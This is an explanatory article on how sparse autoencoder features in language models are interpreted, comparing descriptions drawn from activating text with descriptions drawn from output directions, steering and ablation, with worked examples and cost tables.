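# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features: output directions versus activating tokens

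## How a feature reads from and writes to the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It breaks each activation vector into a limited number of components, called features, from a very large dictionary. A good feature represents something a person can name, such as a landmark or a kind of programming error, which a single neuron of the model rarely does. Training produces only vectors and numbers, so a person or, often, a second language model has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

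One way to interpret a feature is to collect the text that activates it and identify what the passages share. Another is to take the vector that the feature adds to the model's internal state and determine which outputs it makes more likely. These methods use different parts of the feature and can give different answers.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the unembedding

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original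 embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. The stream does no processing itself, but it carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In the notation of *MoRFI* (2026), slightly simplified, a block turns the stream h into h′ in two steps:

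b = h + Attention(LayerNorm(h))

h′ = b + MLP(LayerNorm(b))

LayerNorm rescales the residual stream vector before a layer reads it. The layer then adds its output to the stream, where it stays until a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons subtract in this way. These neurons' output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they would remove what they detect.

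After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Each token's logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's vector in the unembedding, so adding to the stream in the direction of a token's unembedding vector raises that token's logit.

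A language model has to predict the next token, not repeat the current one, so its unembedding is not simply its embedding in reverse. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. The best this model can do is learn which token tends to follow which. In larger models, the same direct path still seems to help predict pairs like "Barack" followed by "Obama". So even without an autoencoder, what a vector represents at the input is distinct from its effect on the output.

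### The autoencoder

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the autoencoder as two equations:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. The encoder matrix W_enc and the bias b_enc turn x into z, a list with one activation value per feature. The function σ sets most of these values to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec and its bias then use the few remaining features to build x̂, an approximate copy of x.

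The list z is much longer than x. The GPT-2 autoencoders used in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They have so many because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts are present at any one token, a long list of mostly zeros is the right format for recovering them.

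Training has to balance an accurate copy against a short list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

over many activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, with dᵢ the decoder vector of feature i and λ the price of using it. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ closes a loophole, since the network could otherwise make every activation tiny and every decoder vector long, and so dodge the penalty without activating fewer features.

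Their three autoencoders had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they did not activate in a sample of ten million tokens. A dead feature still has a decoder vector, which matters when explaining the feature.

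### Two vectors for one feature

Each feature has one column of W_enc and one row of W_dec. The column is its encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature activates on a given x. The row is its output direction, which the SAE multiplies by the activation and adds to the reconstruction. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its output direction alone. Liu and Deng treat a feature as both directions together, arguing that reading and writing are distinct operations and that either direction may be interpretable without the other.

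The training objective doesn't compare a feature's encoder and output directions, and the encoder direction enters the formula only through the activation z. There is some indirect pressure for the two to agree, because a feature that activates on one thing and writes something unrelated would usually make the reconstruction worse. There is also pressure for them to differ, because if two features have similar output directions, an encoder that copied those directions would activate both whenever either was needed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* recalls that early autoencoders tied the two sets of weights together, and that Anthropic's researchers found that untying them helped to tell similar features apart. Their main paper from that period was *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

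Liu and Deng measured the cosine between the vector a feature reads with and the vector it writes with, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and fell to about 0.55 in early ones. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout. So the typical Gemma feature writes roughly what it reads, though the two directions still differ considerably, and they differ more in Llama features. These figures describe two families of autoencoder, and a different training recipe could change them.

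*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two features' output directions does not constrain the similarity of their activation patterns, or vice versa, even when the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. Two features could activate on the same text and contribute quite different vectors, or on different text and contribute similar ones.

### An example: "New" and "York"

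A three-dimensional stream is enough to show the gap. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, each with the same embedding and unembedding vector: (1, 0, 0) for "New", (0, 1, 0) for "York" and (0, 0, 1) for "the". (Gemma 2 also uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama-3.1-8B uses two.) The current stream vector is x = (2, 0, 1).

Suppose one feature has encoder direction (1, 0, 0) and bias −0.5. The dot product of x with the encoder direction is 2, so the activation is z = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The activation depends only on the "New" coordinate, so changing the amount of "York" or "the" in the stream doesn't affect it.

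The feature's output direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the encoder direction. This mismatch is no worse than the average in Gemma's early layers. Multiplying the output direction by the activation gives a contribution of (0.9, 1.2, 0). The feature reads "New" but raises the logit of "York" most, because the unembedding maps this contribution to an increase of 1.2 for "York", 0.9 for "New" and nothing for "the".

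This leaves out the final normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream, so the same contribution counts for less when the rest of the stream is large. Liu and Deng normalise each output direction on its own, which they acknowledge is an approximation. To check it, they compared attention scores with and without normalisation and found nearly the same ranking of features (average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99). This result supports the approximation for attention, but only indirectly for logits.

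### When "writes" is literal

The example appears inconsistent because the feature is supposed to have added 1.2 to the stream vector's "York" coordinate, but the vector was (2, 0, 1), with a "York" coordinate of zero.

When the model runs normally, a feature of an autoencoder on the residual stream doesn't write anything to the stream. The autoencoder decomposes a vector x that the layers below have already produced. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as x = x̂ + ε(x), where ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In their autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M, this remainder held between 1% and 15% of the variance. In the example, with a decoder bias of zero and no other feature active, x̂ is (0.9, 1.2, 0) and the remainder is (1.1, −1.2, 1), so the feature's 1.2 for "York" and the remainder's −1.2 cancel. A trained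 autoencoder would leave a smaller remainder, and other features would do part of the cancelling, but the features would still only describe an existing x.

A sparse autoencoder feature literally writes to the residual stream when a researcher intervenes on the model. If the researcher replaces x with the reconstruction x̂, later layers receive exactly the sum of the features' contributions, and in the example the most probable next token changes from "New" to "York". Changing a feature's activation by hand also adds or subtracts a multiple of its output direction. An MLP neuron writes to the stream without any intervention, since it has its own input and output weights and the model adds its output to the stream. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so its features' output directions approximate something the MLP adds to the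 stream.

This weakens the output-based view less than it may seem to, because what the output direction would do is well defined either way. But a list of the tokens that an output direction favours describes only the direction's contribution, and an intervention is needed to show how that contribution affects the model's behaviour.

### Ablation, steering and two kinds of effect

The two standard interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero. Marks and colleagues define its effect on a single input as the value of some output measure m (say, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is") with the activation at zero, minus the value of m in the untouched run. In practice, ablation means subtracting the feature's activation z times its output direction from the stream. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* subtracts this from the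 original stream vector instead of replacing that vector with the reconstruction, so that reconstruction error doesn't mix with the feature's effect.

Steering raises a feature's activation to push the output towards a concept. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream activation x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and an error term. At every token position, they set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, left the error unchanged, and ran the later layers on the sum. To get interesting results, they typically had to set the feature outside the range of activations seen in the training data, perhaps because a feature normally activates together with several related ones and they changed only one.

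Applied to the example, before any later layer acts, the two operations give these logits:

| Vector in the stream | "New" | "York" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, z = 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| After ablation, z = 0 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 1 |
| After steering to z = 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

Steering the feature to z = 3 moves "York" more than "New", but "New" remains the top prediction until z passes 11.5. A feature's output direction is the direction in which it pushes the residual stream, but whether that push changes the prediction depends on everything else in the stream.

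The table shows the direct effect of an output direction, which is its effect on the logits through the unembedding alone, skipping later layers. Computing it requires only the weights, without running the model on any text. Applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to an internal vector in this way is called the logit lens. The total effect is the change in the logits after all later layers have processed the change in the feature, and measuring it requires running the model.

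A single later neuron can make the total effect differ from the direct effect. Suppose it reads the "York" coordinate and, when that exceeds 0.5, writes (−1, 0, 0) times the excess, which suppresses "New". Steering to z = 3 raises the coordinate to 1.2, so the neuron activates at 0.7 and reduces the effect on "New" from +0.9 (direct) to +0.2 (total). Ablation lowers the coordinate to −1.2, so the neuron stays inactive and the total and direct effects are equal. Steering and ablation therefore need not have equal and opposite effects, even for one feature on one input.

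Real models have thousands of such thresholds. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features whose output directions each look unrelated to a later feature can still combine to move the stream into the region where that feature activates. Comparing output directions one pair at a time would miss this. Estimating the total effect takes less computation with the gradient, which is the slope of the logits with respect to the stream at the current point. Templeton and colleagues call this estimate attribution, and in their case studies it correlated at 0.8 with the effects of ablation. In the example it would miss the neuron, because the neuron is off at the starting point and adds nothing to the gradient.

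The gap probably matters most in the early and middle layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the vectors that MLP and attention layers write into the stream with the unembedding vectors of single tokens. The typical written vector aligned with some token better than a random direction would, but only in the last third of the layers, and even there the baseline model's margin was tiny (for MLPs, a cosine 0.006 above the chance level of 0.143). The paper studied the model's own weights, not the output directions of autoencoder features, so the result applies to features only by analogy. Still, if most of what a middle layer writes is input for later layers, the direct effect of a feature found there may not predict its eventual effect well.

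### What to call the feature

The feature in the example can be named for its input or its output. Its activating tokens, the positions in a text corpus where its activation is high, repeatedly include "New", so an input description would call it a feature for the word "New". Multiplying its output direction by the unembedding ranks "York" highest, so an output description would say that it promotes "York". Marks and colleagues label each feature by either what it activates on or what it causes.

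Someone steering with the feature needs to know that it promotes "York", but someone searching for passages where it is active would look in the wrong places with that label and needs to know that it responds to "New". Templeton and colleagues drew most of their interpretations from activating text. They warned that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something without having any function, so they also ran steering experiments.

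Researchers have defended three ways to explain a feature. Some explain it by the text that activates it and expect its effects to follow from that. Others explain it by its output direction or its measured effect on the model's predictions, because this is how the feature influences what the model does. A third group argues that the right explanation depends on the feature and its layer, because some features mainly detect patterns in the input and others mainly shape the output.

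## The case for describing features by the inputs that activate them

Researchers usually explain a feature by its activating text. A person can read enough passages for a few dozen features but not for millions, so language models now do most of the reading. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and write a short explanation of the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 the explanation without the activations and had it predict how active the neuron would be at each token. They scored the explanation by how well these predictions correlated with the real activations. Bricken and colleagues adapted the procedure to autoencoder features later that year, and Templeton and colleagues used it on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

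### From a corpus to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the pipeline and tested it on autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models. They ran ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, an open text corpus, through the model in chunks of 256 tokens and stored the activations. For each feature, they drew 40 passages of 32 tokens, each containing at least one activating token. They gave these to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open chat model, with delimiters around the activating tokens and the activation values listed after each passage. They asked it to describe concisely what the passages had in common. In a worked example in the prompt, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the correct answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

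The layout of the example text affects how well the descriptions score. Bills and colleagues listed every token next to its activation value. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) got higher-scoring descriptions by leaving the text whole and highlighting the active tokens. They suspect that numbers between the tokens make a passage hard to follow for the model writing the description.

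The choice of passages can also matter a great deal. The strongest activations show the clearest pattern, but they may cover only part of what a feature responds to. Bricken and colleagues used 49 examples from different levels of activation, according to a July 2024 write-up by EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo belongs. Paulo and colleagues compared the strongest passages with samples from the whole range of activations, and the broader samples gave better scores on average. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a description about buffers, things that separate or shield, which sorted 74% of test passages correctly. The broader sample led to a description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it sorted 93% correctly. For another feature, the strongest passages were plainly about food and leftovers, and the resulting description sorted 89% correctly.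 From the full range, the model produced a vague account of prepositions and articles that sorted only 54% correctly.

### Scoring a description

The test that Bills and colleagues used, predicting the activation at every token, became known as simulation scoring. It takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually ran it on a few strongly activating passages and some random ones. Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should instead work as a classifier. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so its description should above all separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

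In detection, the scoring model receives the description and five whole passages and decides which passages fit the description. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, correctly in some passages and at random in others, and the model decides whether the marked tokens match the description. Using both tests helps identify what is wrong with a description. Paulo and colleagues examined one about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, as it was accurate about which words activated the feature but too vague about the contexts in which they did.

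Both scores depend on the inactive passages used for comparison. EleutherAI's write-up gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that eight test passages activate it, five with "don't stop" and three with "won't stop", and eight do not. If the inactive passages are random text that never mentions stopping, the description "the word 'stop'" gets all 16 right, even though it is too broad. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and gets 13 right. Now suppose that four of the inactive passages contain phrases like "bus stop". The broad description then gets only 12 right, while the narrow one still gets 13. Random passages seldom contain the described word, so testing on them rarely shows that a description is too broad. Bills and colleagues had the same problem. One of them found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and was also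 the first on the team to notice that the explanations were too broad.

With random comparison passages, the descriptions by Paulo and colleagues had a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. A typical description therefore sorts about three in four passages correctly, compared with two in four by guessing. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.63 on detection. The scores also correlated fairly well with people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

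A high score is evidence for the description, but much weaker evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions for an autoencoder with random weights scored barely above chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used harder baselines that were only partly random. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Apparently a feature's activation pattern can be easy to describe even when training shaped only part of the feature.

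### What activating text can show

Describing a feature by the inputs that activate it shows what information the model has at a given point. If a feature activates strongly on faulty code and weakly on correct code, the model has distinguished the two by that layer, whether or not the difference affects the next token.

Monitoring and classification require knowing which inputs activate a feature. An alarm for insecure code, for example, can be built without knowing how the feature affects the output. Templeton and colleagues found features for things a monitor might look for, including security vulnerabilities, deception and bioweapons. They also warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

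Passages can also reveal concepts that no single token names. One of Templeton and colleagues' features was active on a misspelt variable name in Python. It could have represented Python, typing errors or both, so they tried other inputs. The feature was active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid arguments to functions, but not on misspellings in English prose. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though not necessarily all of them. Another feature was active on the name of a function if that function added numbers. It was active on "bar" when "bar" was defined to add, inactive when "bar" was defined to multiply, and active when "bar" only called a second function that added. A list of the tokens a feature promotes probably could not convey this dependence on what the function does.

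Finally, anyone can test an input description on new text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, checking whether each neuron activated on all the strings its explanation covered and on no others. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. OpenAI itself said that the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. These results count against the first generation of descriptions more than against the approach, because comparing descriptions with activations revealed the errors. Neurons are also harder to describe than autoencoder features.

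### Specificity, sensitivity and steering

Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of four features, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on how well the text matched the proposed interpretation. Strong activations matched closely, and weak ones less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was also weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. They had picked these four features because their meanings were simple, so the result is weak evidence about the average feature. But they also rated randomly chosen features and neurons, and the features were significantly more specific than the neurons.

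*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that very weak activations probably mean little and that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. This is a reasonable answer for someone studying behaviour, but someone building a monitor would have to ignore activations below some threshold, and would miss passages where the concept is present but the activation is weak.

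The case is weaker on sensitivity, which is whether a feature activates whenever its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues could not measure this rigorously at scale. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features each time. But in a broader test, EleutherAI had a language model write ten passages to match each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, the passages did not activate the feature. The model may have written poor passages, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context. Incomplete coverage is also a problem for a monitor. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder.

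They also used steering to check whether their input descriptions matched the features' effects. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the code error feature high on correct code made the model output a false error message, and setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output that correct code would have produced. When they set the addition feature high on code that did no addition, the model treated the code as if it did.

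These results are better evidence than they may look, because the descriptions could have failed to predict them. The descriptions came only from activating text, and the researchers often intervened where the feature had been inactive. However, the researchers hand-picked the features and pushed them well beyond their normal range. Paulo and colleagues later introduced intervention scoring, which rates how easy such effects are to describe, so that researchers could study them across many features.

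### Whether the description depends on the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues raised an objection to this approach in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before anyone had applied sparse autoencoders to large language models. They studied BERT, an early transformer from Google, by collecting the sentences that most activated a given neuron in each of several datasets. Each collection could suggest a single, simple concept, but the concept changed with the dataset. The same happened with combinations of neurons. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If autoencoder features behave the same way, a simple description of a feature may reflect the corpus as much as the feature itself.

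Sampling across activation levels partly addresses the illusion, which arises from looking at the extremes of each dataset. A description that also has to fit moderate activations is less likely to rest on a few similar sentences. However, this sampling cannot include kinds of text that the corpus lacks.

A wider corpus can help. To describe the neurons of a chat model, Choi and colleagues combined a million real conversations with ten billion tokens of web text. When Paulo and colleagues switched from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile, a large text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, the median detection score rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. They concluded that the choice of corpus doesn't matter much. But Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a plausible concept in every dataset, so similar scores on two corpora don't show that the descriptions agree. Scoring descriptions written from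 one corpus on the other would be a more direct test. The corpus also determines which features get a description. About 15% of the features in one Gemma autoencoder never activated on the RedPajama-v2 sample, against 1% on the Pile.

There is some evidence that autoencoder features are more stable than BERT's neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet the bridge feature also activated on pictures of the bridge. A description that depended on quirks of the text corpus probably would not have applied to images too. This evidence again comes from a feature they had chosen for its clarity.

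Contrasting examples are the most promising reply, because they test a description where it is most likely to fail. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, like the "bus stop" passages above. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, which tend to produce overly broad descriptions and miss features with several meanings. Their method builds a description from separate components, so it can list unrelated meanings, and searches a tree of possible revisions. Bills and colleagues had tried a simpler version, in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing their activations. This also raised the scores.

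### Recent refinements

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, improved descriptions by generating more candidates. A model wrote up to 25 for each neuron, from varying sets of examples, and a second model scored each one by simulation. For one neuron, candidates about technical terms and official documentation scored below 0.1, while "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB'" and the like scored 0.86. On 100 random neurons, the selected descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert, who could also use the scorer to revise. The scorer was trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have biased it towards them, but the machine kept a smaller lead (0.38 to 0.34) under a scorer without that training. Extra candidates brought rapidly diminishing returns. The test passages were mostly strong activations, so these scores also don't measure how well the descriptions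 fit the middle of the activation range.

More recent methods run experiments before settling on a description. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and writes prompts to tell them apart, much as Templeton and colleagues did by hand for the code error feature. On Gemma 2 models, the agent's descriptions were better than those written in one attempt. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests features that supposedly represent reasoning. It inserts individual tokens into other text to see whether these alone activate the feature, and uses a language model to help find counterexamples. If a few typical words are enough to activate the feature, "reasoning" is the wrong description,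 no matter how many of the activating passages contain reasoning.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free prose descriptions with a structured notation. The notation was as accurate as prose, more concise, and more consistent from one feature to the next.

Some tools in everyday use no longer rely on activating text alone. One method on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, gives the model that writes the description 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens the output direction most promotes. EleutherAI's researchers had tried adding promoted tokens in 2024 and saw no significant gain in scores. That isn't surprising, since detection and fuzzing score a description only on how well it predicts activations.

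### What it costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing descriptions for a million features would cost $200 with their setup. Scoring costs far more. Their estimates for 100,000 features, with 100 passages each, were:

| Scoring method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
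| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these 2024 prices, even detection with the cheaper model costs about 30 times as much as writing the description, which helps explain why many descriptions are not thoroughly tested. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had about 12 million features that were not dead. Describing them all would cost about $2,400, scoring them by detection about $71,000, and scoring them by token-by-token simulation with Claude about $26 million.

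Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 describing the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. Three quarters of the money went to generating candidate descriptions, because they had trained a small, cheap model to score them.

The scoring estimates in the table count only the tokens that pass through the scoring model. They exclude the work of running the original model over the corpus and storing the activations, which has to be repeated for every new autoencoder. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the inefficiency of collecting such evidence at scale as one reason to generate descriptions from the output direction without a corpus.

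## The case for describing features by their output direction

Researchers interpreted parts of language models by what they write before sparse autoencoders became common. The approach comes from work on MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, whose neurons each have an input vector and an output vector, much as autoencoder features do. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that such a layer works like a memory that the model looks things up in. Leaving out the biases, the layer computes

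MLP(x) = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ is the key of neuron i, vᵢ is its value and φ is a nonlinear function. The dot product with the key measures how well the current input matches the entry, and the layer adds the value to the residual stream in proportion to the result. An autoencoder's decomposition has the same form, with the encoder direction as the key and the output direction as the value, but with many more entries. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An autoencoder with 32,000 features for GPT-2 has about 42 times as many.

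Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the input, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follow it. If so, the value should favour tokens that come after the activating text, not those in it, as with the feature that activates on "New" and promotes "York". A follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), treated each value as an update to the model's output distribution, which one can interpret from the tokens it promotes.

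The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It originally applied the unembedding to the whole residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict at that point. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), Bloom and Lin applied it to the output directions of autoencoder features and examined how the resulting logits are distributed over the vocabulary. According to Liu and Deng's summary, they confirmed that many features promote or suppress specific tokens.

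The tokens a feature promotes can look nothing like the text that activates it. Liu and Deng (2026) show an example in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, the first version of their paper. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used one feature's activating text to describe the feature as being about genetics, but its output direction promotes the word "among". The description may well be right about where the feature is active, since genetics papers often compare traits among populations. But judging by the weights, amplifying the feature to make the model being interpreted write about genetics would mostly raise the probability of "among".

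### VocabProj

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned the logit lens into an automatic method for describing features, which they call VocabProj. For a feature f with output direction v_f, it computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. The vector w has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. VocabProj gives the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest to GPT-4o mini, with instructions to find a common theme, disregard noise and answer in one sentence.

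In Gemma and Llama models, the normalisation divides v_f by a measure of its length and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed learned weight. The division scales every entry of w by the same factor, so their order stays the same. It also removes the length of v_f, so w shows which tokens the direction favours over others, but not how strongly the feature affects the output on a given text.

Each feature has two vectors and each model has two token matrices, so pairing them gives four possible token lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four on 140 features, then compared the embedding with the unembedding on 700 more. They chose the output direction with the unembedding, but the margins were small. In the larger comparison, 41% of the Gemma-2-2B descriptions passed with the unembedding and 37% with the embedding. The figures were 14% and 12% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 20% and 13% for GPT-2.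 Since Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, its gap must come from noise or from a difference in processing.

The test was also an odd way to judge an output description, because it measured how well the description fit the feature's inputs. A description passed if text written to match it activated the feature more than unrelated text did. Liu and Deng give a better reason for the same choice. The encoder reads a residual stream that began as token embeddings, and the decoder's output goes on towards the unembedding, so any other pairing ignores the order in which the model computes.

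### TokenChange

VocabProj measures the direct effect, because it skips every layer between the autoencoder and the unembedding. The other method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose, TokenChange, measures the total effect. It runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile and records the logits at every position. It then runs the model again with the feature clamped, meaning held at a high activation m, and averages the change in the logit of each token t over all 1,024 positions:

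Δₜ = average of [logitₜ with the feature at m − logitₜ in the untouched run]

GPT-4o mini receives the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most, and writes a description from them.

Because the prompts are random and most features are inactive on most text, TokenChange largely measures a feature's effect in contexts where it would normally be inactive. Averaging also hides effects that depend on context. If a feature raises one token's logit by 3 in a tenth of contexts and doesn't change it elsewhere, the average change is 0.3. A token whose logit rises by 0.5 everywhere would rank higher, even if only the first effect matters on real text.

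Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal. The label "correlative" somewhat understates VocabProj, because the direct path through the unembedding is one of the causal paths from a feature to the output, and the weights determine it almost completely. The two methods also often agree. For a feature in layer 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, VocabProj produced a description about days, weeks and months, and TokenChange produced one about weeks and weekends, with some programming terms mixed in. The researchers left TokenChange out of a manual comparison of descriptions because its results often resembled those of VocabProj. The direct effect therefore probably captures the theme of the total effect for many features, though the exact tokens may differ.

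The methods differ more in how much compute they need. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every MLP neuron of Gemma-2-2B from activating text takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, even with a small corpus of 3.2 million tokens. VocabProj takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴, about 140 times fewer. Their figure for TokenChange is lower still, at 9.9 × 10¹³, but it appears not to count a separate run for each feature. TokenChange needs these runs because it clamps one feature at a time, whereas one pass over a corpus collects the activations of all features at once. By their own formula, running the model on 1,024 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations, so doing this for each of the model's roughly 240,000 MLP neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁸, far more than the corpus method. TokenChange therefore needs little compute only when describing a few features, while VocabProj can describe all of them with little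 compute.

### Self-explanation

The model itself can also describe an output direction, using a method from *Self-explaining SAE Features* (Kharlapenko et al., 2024). The researcher writes a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder word, then puts a multiple of the feature's output direction into the residual stream at the placeholder's position. Later layers process the direction as though it were the word's meaning, and the text the model generates is the description.

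One can insert a multiple of a feature's output direction at a placeholder in a prompt and ask the model what the placeholder means, which removes the need to guess a theme from a list of tokens. The answer can be a phrase or a sentence, so it could name a concept that no single token expresses. However, the answer depends on the prompt's wording and on the multiple. If the multiple is too small, the placeholder stays meaningless, and if it is too large, it may disrupt the answer. The model may also answer fluently when the direction means nothing to it.

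Self-explanation captures a feature's total effect in only one unusual context, where the feature's direction replaces a word in a question, and it doesn't measure the direct effect. The model's answer depends on how later layers process the direction in that context. A feature that promotes "among" in scientific prose might produce a definition of "among", a remark about groups or something unrelated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test methods of this kind but suggest exploring them.

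### Why start from the output

The main argument for describing a feature by its output direction is that the feature can affect later layers only through that direction. Two features that activate on the same tokens but have different output directions would get identical descriptions based on their activating tokens, yet swapping one for the other would change what the model computes. A description meant to explain the model's behaviour therefore has to include what the feature changes.

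Liu and Deng also argue that because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations that later layers use, its features should inherit the functions of those activations. This is a reason to expect that many features have a function, but it doesn't seem to show that every feature does, because the training objective rewards an accurate copy of the whole activation vector, including any parts that later layers ignore.

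The argument is strongest for steering, where the goal is to change the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output descriptions usually matched a steered model's text better than input descriptions did, while input descriptions were better at identifying activating text. Because the output direction doesn't show when a feature is active, they argue that a full description needs to cover both the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on the output.

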